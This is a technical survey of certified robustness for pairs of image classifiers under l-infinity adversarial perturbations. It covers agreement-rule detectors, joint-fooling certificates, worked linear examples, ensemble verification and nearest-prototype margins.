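# Certified robustness of classifier pairs against l-infinity bounded adversarial perturbations

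## What a robustness guarantee for two classifiers says

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers that an attacker chooses so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the example of a picture of an elephant that a network labels correctly. After a subtle alteration, which a person might take for a harmless imaging artifact, the network confidently labels the picture a clock.

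One family of defences runs two classifiers on the same input and treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack. A perturbation tailored to one classifier may leave the other's label unchanged or change it to a different wrong label, but an attacker who knows about both classifiers can target both. Ruling out such an attack requires a proof that, for a given pair and a given input, no small perturbation makes both classifiers give the same wrong label. To give such a proof, one must define "small" and state exactly what is to be proved.

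### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is then a list of 3,072 changes, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual ways to measure it:

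- The l0 size is the number of pixels that change, however large each change is.
- The l2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of changes.
- The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate. An l-infinity budget ε lets the attacker alter every coordinate at once, but none of them by more than ε.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so l-infinity budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps in either direction, less than 1% of the range. A budget of 8/255 allows eight steps, about 3%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Its l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

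Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of l2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. Changing them all by 2/255 produces a length of only 0.43. A proof that covers every l2 change up to 0.5 therefore also covers the l-infinity budget of 2/255, but not the full budget of 8/255.

Even very small budgets can be enough for an attacker. Carlini and Wagner got an ImageNet network to mislabel a picture by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255. Whether 8/255 still counts as small is debatable. The convention assumes that the true label survives any change within the budget, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that this sometimes fails. They showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model,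 which reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detection methods spot nearly all of them. AutoAttack targets the classifier and is not designed to evade a detector, so a high detection rate against it is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who tries to hide.

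### Certificates and lists of attacks

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a defence that resists known attacks can still fail against new ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried.

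A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every perturbation within the budget. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%. Its error without an attack was 4.2%. The 35% bound is high compared with the error rates that other defences report against known attacks, but no future attack within that budget can exceed it.

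A linear classifier with two classes shows how such a proof can work. Suppose the true class beats the other by a margin m, and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The worst l-infinity attack moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that reduces the margin, lowering it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. With w = (3, −1), m = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.4 and stays positive, so the label cannot change. The same proof works for any ε below the certified radius, which is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

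Deep networks have no such formula, and the exact calculation is intractable in general. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, instead enclose all the outputs an attacker could reach in a larger, simpler set. If the label is the same throughout the larger set, no allowed perturbation can change it. If the label varies, the test is inconclusive, because the points where it changes may be ones that no allowed perturbation reaches. As Croce and colleagues point out, a network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between a lower bound from certificates, which is often well below the true value, and an upper bound from attacks.

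### The agreement rule and three properties of a pair

Suppose two classification rules, or heads, read the same input. The agreement rule accepts a label if both heads give it and otherwise rejects the input, written as the output ⊥. Two papers from 2018 use versions of this idea. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* passes the outputs of two separately trained networks to a third classifier that checks for mismatches, and *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* compares an ordinary classifier with a network that places similar images close together. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) applies the plain agreement rule to two heads that share one set of features.

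There are at least three things one might want to prove about such a pair on a clean input x with true label t, and they are easy to run together:

- **Both heads stay correct.** Every input within ε of x gets the label t from both heads.
- **No joint fooling.** No input within ε of x gets the same wrong label from both heads.
- **The heads always agree.** Every input within ε of x gets one and the same label from both heads, right or wrong.

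The table lists everything that can happen at a perturbed input and which outcomes each property permits.

| What the heads output | Agreement rule | Both heads stay correct | No joint fooling | The heads always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true label | Accepts the right label | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| One right, one wrong | Rejects | Excluded | Permitted | Excluded |
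| Two different wrong labels | Rejects | Excluded | Permitted | Excluded |
| The same wrong label | Accepts a wrong label | Excluded | Excluded | Permitted |

Only the bottom row is an undetected error. Requiring constant agreement does not exclude it, because two copies of one network always agree and so detect nothing. Requiring both heads to stay correct excludes it, but also excludes the two middle rows, where the detector catches the error. Ruling out joint fooling excludes only the bottom row, so it is the property a detector needs, and a joint certificate proves that it holds.

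If the heads always agree and never share a wrong label in the ball (the set of inputs within ε of x), both must be correct everywhere in it. A joint certificate is weaker than a guarantee that both heads are correct, so it can hold even when one head can fail. In that case, some perturbation in the ball makes the pair reject.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, define exactly this property for any number of models and call it "unanimity-robust". Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, use the same event to score attacks on a two-model detector, counting an attack as successful if both models give the same incorrect label. Their score is the share of test inputs on which a particular attack succeeded, whereas a joint certificate has to cover all attacks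 within the budget.

Jonas and Evans describe two ways to get such a guarantee. The simple way is to certify a single model, since a model that never errs within the ball can never share an error. The other is to average the models' scores and certify the average. If the true class has a higher average score than a rival class u at some perturbed input, at least one model must score the true class above u, so the models cannot both output u. That model may differ from one point of the ball to the next, so this method can succeed on inputs where neither model is robust alone.

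On MNIST with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, Jonas and Evans certified 72.7% of test images for a single network trained to be robust on all digits. Two pairs of networks, with each network specialising in half of the digits, reached 74.7% and 77.3% under the agreement rule. Certifying the averaged scores raised these figures to 75.9% and 78.1%. Although the gains are modest and come from tiny networks on an easy dataset, they are improvements in proven robustness.

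### Robust risk with detection

A guarantee against joint fooling does not limit false alarms. For example, suppose the second head always outputs the label after the first head's in the list. The two never agree, so they never share a wrong label, and the pair has a perfect joint certificate at every input while rejecting all of them. In practice, the two pairs that Jonas and Evans tested rejected 5.0% and 6.0% of clean digits, and an ensemble of ten networks rejected 9.7%.

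Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, works with a measure that closes this loophole. For a detector f, the robust risk with detection at budget ε is the probability, over clean inputs x with true label t, that

$$f(x) \neq t \quad \text{or} \quad f(x') \notin \{t, \bot\} \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

So the detector handles an input robustly only if it labels the clean version correctly and then either labels correctly or rejects every perturbed version. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure. For a pair under the agreement rule, this comes to two requirements: both heads give the true label on the clean input, and no joint fooling is possible within the budget. (Tramèr uses the measure to prove that detection and classification are closely related problems.)

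Tramèr's measure makes the comparison between a single network and the better of Jonas and Evans's two pairs less clear-cut. The pair has a joint certificate on 77.3% of digits and rejects 6.0% of clean ones. Its guarantee under the measure is 77.3% if none of the rejected digits are certified and 71.3% if all of them are, which is slightly below the single network's 72.7%. Jonas and Evans's breakdown for their ten-network ensemble lists certified and rejected digits as separate groups, which suggests the higher figure.

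The measure does not penalize rejecting a perturbed input. That seems right when a person can review the rejected cases. But an attacker who only wants a car to stop reading road signs would be satisfied with rejections, and the measure does not count them as successful attacks.

### Checking a certificate on the input received

All of this assumes a clean input whose true label is known, as in a test set. When a system is in use, it receives an input z whose true label is unknown, as are the original input and whether anyone has tampered with z.

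For a single classifier, Wong and Kolter solve this problem by checking whether the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the ε-ball around z. If it does, and an attacker made z by changing an original input x by at most ε, then x also lies in that ball, because distance is the same in both directions. So x has the same label as z, and the attack did not change the label. The check requires no knowledge of x or of how the attacker worked.

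The system rejects any input that fails the check. This catches every label-changing attack within the budget, but it also rejects some unperturbed inputs near a boundary between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the check into the network as an extra output class meaning "cannot certify". They also show that a check at ε/2 is enough if the original input would pass it too, because the midpoint between the original and the received input is then within ε/2 of both and must share its label with each.

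The check guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the classifier mislabels the original input, it also mislabels z, and z is still certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label, which passes every check but is useless. The check also doesn't cover changes larger than the budget. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built visually subtle changes of this kind that moved inputs deep into the region of a wrong class, where they received valid certificates.

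The code that checks robustness can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found bugs in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released. They rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network so that the certifier reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits as correctly labelled and robust at an l2 budget of 1.58. They then found adversarial perturbations within that budget for 8,682 of those digits. Their own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof of its code.

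The same argument works for a pair. Suppose both heads give z the label y, and we check that they don't agree on any other label at any point within ε of z. This is the no-joint-fooling property centred on the received input, with the accepted label in place of the true one. If the check passes and both heads label the original input correctly, then y is the true label, because the heads agree on the original, which lies in the ball, and y is the only label they can agree on there. Neither head has to be constant on the ball. However, both heads must be right about the original, whereas a check that finds one head constant around z requires only that head to be right.

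## When one perturbation can fool both classifiers

Two classifiers can each be easy to fool but hard to fool with the same perturbation, because a perturbation that lowers one classifier's margin may raise the other's. For linear heads, a short calculation gives the exact budget at which a single perturbation can fool both. The derivation below uses standard steps but does not come from a published paper.

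### The exact condition for two linear heads

Fix one wrong label. For a linear head, the margin by which the true label beats it changes linearly with the perturbation δ:

$$M_1(\delta) = m_1 + w_1\cdot\delta, \qquad M_2(\delta) = m_2 + w_2\cdot\delta.$$

The margins on the clean input are m₁ and m₂, and their gradients w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each margin responds to each coordinate. A margin of zero or less counts as a failure, so the pair is safe if every allowed δ leaves at least one margin positive.

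Now choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and mix the margins: λM₁ + (1−λ)M₂. As with a plain average, at least one of the two margins is positive wherever the mixture is. The mixture is itself linear, so the worst l-infinity attack lowers it by ε times the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the mixed gradient. The pair is therefore safe if some λ satisfies

$$\lambda m_1 + (1-\lambda)m_2 \;>\; \varepsilon\,\|\lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)w_2\|_1.$$

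Conversely, if no λ satisfies this inequality, some perturbation within the budget fools both heads. Each allowed perturbation gives a point (M₁, M₂). The allowed perturbations form a cube and the margins are linear, so these points fill a convex shape. A perturbation fools both heads when its point lies in the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or less. If the shape doesn't touch this quadrant, a straight line separates the two, and the slope of that line gives a λ that satisfies the inequality. This is a case of the minimax theorem, under which the best the attacker can do against the pair equals the best guarantee that any single λ provides.

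Setting λ to 1 or 0 puts all the weight on one head and gives the ordinary certificate for that head, so the joint radius is never smaller than the larger of the two individual radii. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, state the ordinary certificate as the margin divided by the l1 norm of the weights.

For an example where it is strictly larger, take w₁ = (3, 1), w₂ = (1, −3) and m₁ = m₂ = 1. Both gradients have l1 norm 4, so each head alone has a certified radius of 1/4 = 0.25. The mixed gradient is (1 + 2λ, 4λ − 3), and its l1 norm is smallest at λ = 3/4, where it equals (2.5, 0). The mixed margin is still 1, so the joint radius is 1/2.5 = 0.4. At that budget the perturbation δ = (−0.4, 0.2) brings both margins to exactly zero:

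- Head 1: 1 + 3(−0.4) + 1(0.2) = 0.
- Head 2: 1 + 1(−0.4) − 3(0.2) = 0.

At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fool either head but not both at once. The perturbation (−0.3, −0.3) lowers head 1's margin to −0.2 but raises head 2's to 1.6, because lowering the second coordinate moves the two margins in opposite directions. The heads then disagree, and the agreement rule rejects the input.

### Which differences between heads help

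The table applies the same formula to other pairs of heads. Every head has a clean margin of 1 and an individual radius of 0.25. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Gradients | Cosine similarity | Joint radius |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
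| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (3, 1) and (1, −3) | 0 | 0.4 |
| (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | −1 | No limit |

Pairing heads with identical gradients does not increase the joint radius, and neither does pairing heads with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4), even though these rely on different coordinates. An l-infinity bound lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full amount, so attacking one of these two heads leaves the full budget for attacking the other. The heads with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a much higher cosine similarity, yet their joint radius is larger.

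For l-infinity attacks, the joint radius depends on whether the two heads' gradients have opposite signs at any coordinate. If they don't, the l1 norm of the mixed gradient is the weighted average of the two heads' l1 norms, and the joint radius equals the larger individual radius. For l2 attacks, the relevant measure is the angle between the gradients. Both right-angled pairs in the table have a joint l2 radius √2 times that of each head.

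With thousands of coordinates, the two gradients will nearly always have opposite signs on some of them. If the gradients have equal size and behave like random normal vectors with correlation c, the joint l-infinity radius is about √(2/(1+c)) times the individual one. This makes it 41% larger for uncorrelated gradients, but only about 3% larger at a correlation of 0.9. Two heads trained on the same task may well be closer to the second case.

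If two classifiers have opposite gradients, no perturbation of any size can fool both, because whatever lowers one margin raises the other. This protection is useless for linear heads. The gradients of a linear head are the same at every input, so no input makes both heads score the second label above the first, and the pair can never accept a genuine member of the second class. *TRS* (2021), which introduces a training method for ensembles, avoids this by penalising the absolute value of the cosine between the gradients, so that training pushes them towards right angles instead of opposite directions.

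A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so two networks whose gradients oppose each other near one input need not have this problem elsewhere. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines a "diversity condition" under which no small step lowers every model's confidence at once. Two models with nonzero gradients meet it only if their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, while three models can meet it with gradients 120 degrees apart. The condition doesn't account for margins, so a pair that fails it can still have a useful certificate if its clean margins are large.

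### More than two classes

With many classes, the test runs once for each wrong label, so ten classes require nine tests. Each run may use a different λ. If every test succeeds, no perturbation within the budget can make both heads predict the same wrong label.

A failed test shows that some perturbation makes both heads score the wrong label u above the true label. This does not prove that joint fooling is possible, because joint fooling requires both heads to output the same wrong label, and one of them may score a third label above both u and the true label. A third label doesn't matter for a single head, since any rival that overtakes the true label changes the output.

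The exact test checks whether any allowed δ makes both heads score u above every other label. With ten classes, this requires 18 linear inequalities for each wrong label, which a linear program can check. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) uses the same geometry to find the best l2 attack on several linear classifiers. Each combination of output labels corresponds to a convex region of inputs, and the attack searches these regions one by one. For two heads with ten classes, nine of the 100 combinations are undetected errors at any given input.

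### From linear heads to neural networks

Half of the argument also holds for neural networks. For any fixed λ, if a verifier proves that the mixed margin stays positive throughout the ball, the heads cannot both predict the wrong label. The averaging certificate of Jonas and Evans is the case λ = 1/2. In the worked example above, averaging would certify a radius of 1/3, which is more than either head's 0.25 but less than the exact radius of 0.4.

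Averaging can also do worse than a single head. Suppose both heads have margin 1 and their gradients are (1, 0) and (10, 0), giving radii of 1 and 0.1. The average has a gradient of (5.5, 0) and a radius of 0.18, whereas λ = 1 gives a radius of 1. So certifying the average is not always less strict than certifying one model on its own, although Jonas and Evans describe it that way and the totals for all the ensembles they report match their description.

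Choosing λ well also corrects for differences in scale. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves its labels unchanged but gives the network ten times the influence on a plain average. RobBoost, the method in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019), rescales each network's margins before finding the best weights. For each network, it computes a linear function that stays below the network's margin everywhere in the ball. It then mixes these functions, and the certified margin is the mixture's constant term minus ε times the l1 norm of its slopes. This has the same form as the condition for linear heads.

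Mixing the linear functions before looking for the worst perturbation can give a certificate when the separate worst cases do not. In the worked example at ε = 0.3, each head's lowest margin is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so every weighted average of the two is also −0.2. Mixing the functions first, with λ = 3/4, gives a lowest margin of 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.25. Separate worst-case margins can never certify more than the better head does alone, because they omit the fact that the two worst cases need different perturbations.

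With 12 certifiable MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, RobBoost had a verified error (the share of inputs without a certificate) of 34%, compared with 36% for a plain average. Zhang and colleagues had to choose one set of weights for all inputs because the weights define their classifier. Under the agreement rule, λ appears only in the proof, so it can differ for every input and every wrong label. The possible gain for a pair is therefore larger than results for weighted ensembles suggest.

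A certificate for the mixture requires knowledge of how both heads respond. In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) combine the output probabilities of an accurate network with those of a robust one. They assume nothing about the accurate network's robustness. If the robust network has weight α of at least 1/2, the mixture keeps its label wherever the robust network's lead is at least (1−α)/α. At α = 0.75 the required lead is 1/3. For a robust network whose clean lead is 0.9, the certified radius falls to 63% of what the network has by itself. Bai and colleagues accept this smaller radius in exchange for higher accuracy on clean inputs. For a joint certificate, putting all the weight on the robust network would be better.

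The converse fails for neural networks, where a pair can be jointly safe even though no single λ proves it. Suppose one perturbation gives margins of −3 and 1, another gives 1 and −3, and every other perturbation leaves at least one margin positive. The first perturbation requires λ below 1/4 and the second requires λ above 3/4. Splitting the ball into parts and using a different λ in each can solve the problem, but takes more computation.

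Randomising between those two perturbations gives both heads an average margin of −1. In general, if no λ works, the attacker can randomise over perturbations so that both average margins are zero or less. With linear heads, the average of those perturbations is a single perturbation that fools both, but with neural networks it may fool neither. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) proves a related equivalence for a whole training set. Some weighted ensemble correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example if and only if, for every probability distribution over attacked examples, some available classifier chooses the true label more often than the attacker's target by a fixed amount.

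### Ensembles that certify less than their members

*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds that diverse gradients and large confidence margins are necessary and sufficient for an ensemble of sufficiently smooth models to be certifiably robust. The formula for linear heads reflects both conditions, since conflicting gradients shrink the right-hand side and large margins raise the left.

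Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Certifying Ensembles*. They use bounds on how fast each member's scores can change to compare the perturbations that a weighted ensemble can certify with those that its members can certify. If the members choose different labels on the clean input, some choice of weights puts the ensemble exactly on a boundary between classes, where it certifies nothing. If they all choose the same label, the ensemble certifies at least the perturbations that every member certifies.

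The possible improvement is also small when the members are already robust. With ten classes, if the most confident member's top class leads its runner-up by 0.8 in probability, no weighting can raise the ensemble's lead above 0.89. If that member's lead is 0.2, the limit is 0.56. In experiments with real networks, the ensemble's certificate was smaller than those of its members on more than half of the inputs.

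These results are less discouraging for a pair under the agreement rule, which rejects any input on which the heads disagree. The pair therefore accepts no error in the case where the ensemble certifies nothing. Petrov and colleagues also count an ensemble as a clear improvement only if it certifies more than the union of its members' sets. For a pair, the union is enough, because every perturbation in it leaves at least one head correct. In the worked example at ε = 0.3, at least one head is correct at every point of the ball, although neither is correct throughout it.

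Experiments by Jonas and Evans suggest that how the members differ matters more than how many there are. Their averaged ensembles certified 85.3% of MNIST digits with five networks and 85.6% with ten, compared with 78.1% for their best pair. In all three, each network specialised in protecting certain true digits. A pair whose networks specialised in blocking attacks towards certain target digits certified only 35.6%. Each network in that pair learned to resist only half of the targets, and the one for odd targets could be certified against every target on just 21.1% of digits.

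A certificate also has to describe what the combined system does throughout the ball. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the certificates of cascades, a popular kind of ensemble, can fail this requirement. A cascade tries its models in order and uses the first one that can certify its own output. Suppose that at input x the first model cannot certify its output and the second certifies the label "cat". At another input x′ in the ball around x, the first model may certify "dog". The cascade then returns "dog", even though it certified "cat" for the whole ball. Choosing a different λ for each input cannot cause this error, because λ does not affect which label the pair returns.

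### Bounds on how far attacks transfer

A different line of work asks how often an attack on one model also succeeds against another. *TRS* defines a targeted attack as transferring if both models label the clean input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the perturbed one, which is joint fooling with a specified label. It bounds the probability of this event from both sides. The lower bound rises as the models' gradients become more similar, so sufficiently similar models must share some attacks. For l2 perturbations of size at most ε, the upper bound is

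$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The ξ terms are the models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target label. B bounds the size of the gradients, β bounds how fast they change, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The square root appears because a single direction cannot align fully with two different gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the direction that best aligns with both has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

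The gradient similarity S makes little difference to this bound until the perturbation budget ε is so large that the bound may no longer apply. For example, suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ_min = 5, B = 1 and β = 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the bound is 2.4% for perpendicular gradients and 2.5% for identical ones. At ε = 2, it is 17% for perpendicular gradients, but it does not apply to identical ones because the denominator is zero.

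Perpendicular gradients are not enough unless the classifiers are also smooth, because two winding decision boundaries can run close together while crossing at right angles almost everywhere. When *TRS* encouraged only perpendicular gradients in training, the MNIST ensemble's accuracy fell to 0% under PGD, a standard gradient attack, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. Adding a penalty for large gradients near each input raised accuracy to 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01, the penalty raised it from 0% to 50.5%. These results apply only to particular attacks. EAD, an attack not limited by an l-infinity budget, still reduced the improved MNIST ensemble's accuracy to 1.4%.

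The transfer bound is hard to use as a guarantee. It limits the share of inputs on which attacks transfer but does not identify which inputs are safe. Its ℓ_min is a minimum over all inputs, so a single input that either model confidently assigns to the target label makes the bound inapplicable. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) refines the bound by giving each model its own limits on gradient size and smoothness, but the refined bound still applies to a population of inputs rather than to individual ones.

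Results that assume independent errors are even further from a certificate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies majority votes among models of nearly equal accuracy and proves that the vote's probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of models if they fail independently. For example, if each model fails on 30% of attacked inputs, a majority vote of five fails on 16% and a majority vote of eleven on 8%. The paper extends the result to weakly correlated failures, but an attacker who designs one perturbation against all the models is deliberately making their failures coincide.

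### Verifying two networks together

A verifier can search directly for joint failures instead of bounding a mixture. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) combine two networks into one larger network in which both receive the same input. A verifier then either finds a perturbation that makes both networks wrong or proves that none exists.

They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Within each group, the networks differed only in the randomness of their training. For every pair they checked 200 inputs at six l-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, making 108,000 checks in all. The verifier found joint errors in 31% of the MNIST checks and 61% of the Fashion-MNIST checks, so varying the randomness of training does not prevent shared failures at these budgets.

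Amir and colleagues designed three gradient attacks to find joint errors, and the strongest found only 27,703 of the 49,978. Failing to find a joint error is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even for networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons.

Their definition of a joint error does not require the two wrong labels to match. In one of their illustrations, one network labels a perturbed "9" as a "2" and the other labels the same image as a "7", which the agreement rule would reject. Their counts therefore include errors that a detector would catch, and the rate of joint fooling could be much lower. Testing for joint fooling would only require changing the condition on the outputs and running one query for each wrong label.

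Checking a pair takes far less time than checking a larger ensemble. On MNIST, a pair usually took a few seconds, and about 1% of checks timed out. For five networks, 35% of checks were unfinished after 24 hours. In principle, though, checking a pair is at least as hard as checking a single network, because fooling two identical networks is the same as fooling one. The single-network problem is already NP-complete for ReLU networks.

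*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same side-by-side construction to compare a full network with a simplified version of itself. It proves that their scores for the correct class stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a ball. Replacing the condition on the outputs would again turn the check into one for joint fooling.

More specialised tools track the difference between two computations layer by layer. Suppose two copies of a network receive the same input and each produce a number between 0 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately shows only that their difference is between −1 and 1, whereas tracking the difference shows that it is always 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar case and extends the technique to prove that nearby inputs always give nearby outputs.

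*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) applies difference tracking to pairs of distinct networks, such as an original and a copy with some connections pruned. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, its tool VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. It certified 327% more queries on a form of equivalence that takes the networks' confidence into account.

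These speedups are unlikely to carry over to a detector because they depend on the networks having similar weights, while a detector benefits from heads that respond differently. Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking differences between two networks does not help to prove that they always choose the same label, although one perturbation could still fool both networks even if they always agreed.

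*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves difference tracking by splitting hard problems into cases. Its tool, SABRE, splits the perturbations by which of two runs gives a neuron the larger input, and this tightens the bounds in each case. Across 817 problems, including ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, SABRE solved more problems and was faster than methods that split on the sign of a single neuron's input. However, it compares two runs of the same network on different inputs, whereas joint fooling concerns two classifiers on the same input.

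If two heads share an encoder, as in the KoALA detector, the verifier has to analyse that encoder only once because both heads receive the same features. It then has to compute how far those features must move before both heads choose the same wrong prototype.

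## How far apart class prototypes must be

KoALA's two heads compare an embedding with the same class prototypes and differ only in how they measure similarity. Whether one perturbation can fool both therefore depends on where the prototypes lie as well as on the two measures. The calculation is simplest for an attacker who can change each feature directly by at most ε. An attacker who controls only the pixels has less freedom, because every change must pass through the encoder.

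### The hypothesis margin

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more labelled prototypes and gives each input the label of the closest one. The prototypes can be class means or learned parameters. For a correctly classified input, the hypothesis margin is half the difference between its distances to the nearest wrong-class prototype and the nearest right-class prototype. If these distances are 5 and 3, the hypothesis margin is 1.

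This number is a certified radius. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, then by the triangle inequality the distance to the right prototype grows by at most r, and the distance to any wrong prototype shrinks by at most r. The difference between the two therefore falls by at most 2r. In the example, a move of less than 1 leaves the right prototype less than 4 away and every wrong one more than 4 away, so the label can't change.

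The name comes from an older definition, which measures how far the prototypes, rather than the input, can move before the label changes. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved that half the difference also gives this distance, provided the distance function comes from a norm or a seminorm (a norm that may give some nonzero vectors a length of zero). *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that the certificate needs only a symmetric, non-negative distance that obeys the triangle inequality. KL divergence and KoALA's count of changed features both violate that inequality, so this proof covers neither of KoALA's heads.

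Once the classifier has computed its distances, the certificate requires almost no further computation. Saralajew and colleagues tested it with the l-infinity distance, using images as prototypes. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, they certified 79.4% of the test digits, while accuracy under a PGD attack was 83.6%. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, certified accuracy was 20.4% and accuracy under attack was 20.5%, so the certificate was almost exact. But this classifier labelled only 40.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a neural network in the same comparison reached a certified accuracy of 32.0%.

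The hypothesis margin can also be used to check a received input, which is rejected if its margin is ε or less. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, this check falsely rejected about 20% of the digits. Saralajew and colleagues found that most of the rejected 9s were close to a prototype of a 4, so many of the rejected digits resembled another class.

### The exact radius for Euclidean distance

For Euclidean distance, one can calculate the exact radius instead of a lower bound. Write p for the embedding, c* for the true class's prototype and ĉ for a rival's, with one prototype per class. Comparing distances gives the same label as comparing squared distances, so take the margin to be the difference between the squares. After a perturbation δ it is

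$$\|p+\delta-\hat c\|_2^2-\|p+\delta-c^*\|_2^2 \;=\; \|p-\hat c\|_2^2-\|p-c^*\|_2^2 \;+\; 2\,\delta\cdot(c^*-\hat c).$$

The terms in ‖δ‖² cancel, which leaves a linear function of δ. A Euclidean prototype head with one prototype per class is therefore a linear head. Its worst l-infinity perturbation moves every feature by ε from the true prototype's side towards the rival's, δ = −ε·sign(c* − ĉ), and lowers the margin by 2ε times the l1 norm of c* − ĉ. The margin reaches zero at

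$$r_\infty=\frac{\|p-\hat c\|_2^2-\|p-c^*\|_2^2}{2\,\|c^*-\hat c\|_1}.$$

With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest of these values. For l2 perturbations, the l2 norm replaces the l1 norm in the denominator. Voráček and Hein derive both versions and extend them to several prototypes per class, where computing the exact radius requires solving a few small optimisation problems for each input.

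The exact l2 radius can be much larger than the hypothesis margin. For example, if the true prototype is at (0, 0), the rival at (2, 0) and the embedding at (0, 10), the distances from the embedding to the prototypes are 10 and about 10.2, so the hypothesis margin is only about 0.1. But the embedding is 1 away from the class boundary, which is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes. The second coordinate adds a lot to both distances without helping to tell the classes apart. In general, the exact l2 radius equals the hypothesis margin multiplied by the ratio of the sum of the two distances to the distance between the prototypes. By the triangle inequality, this ratio is at least 1.

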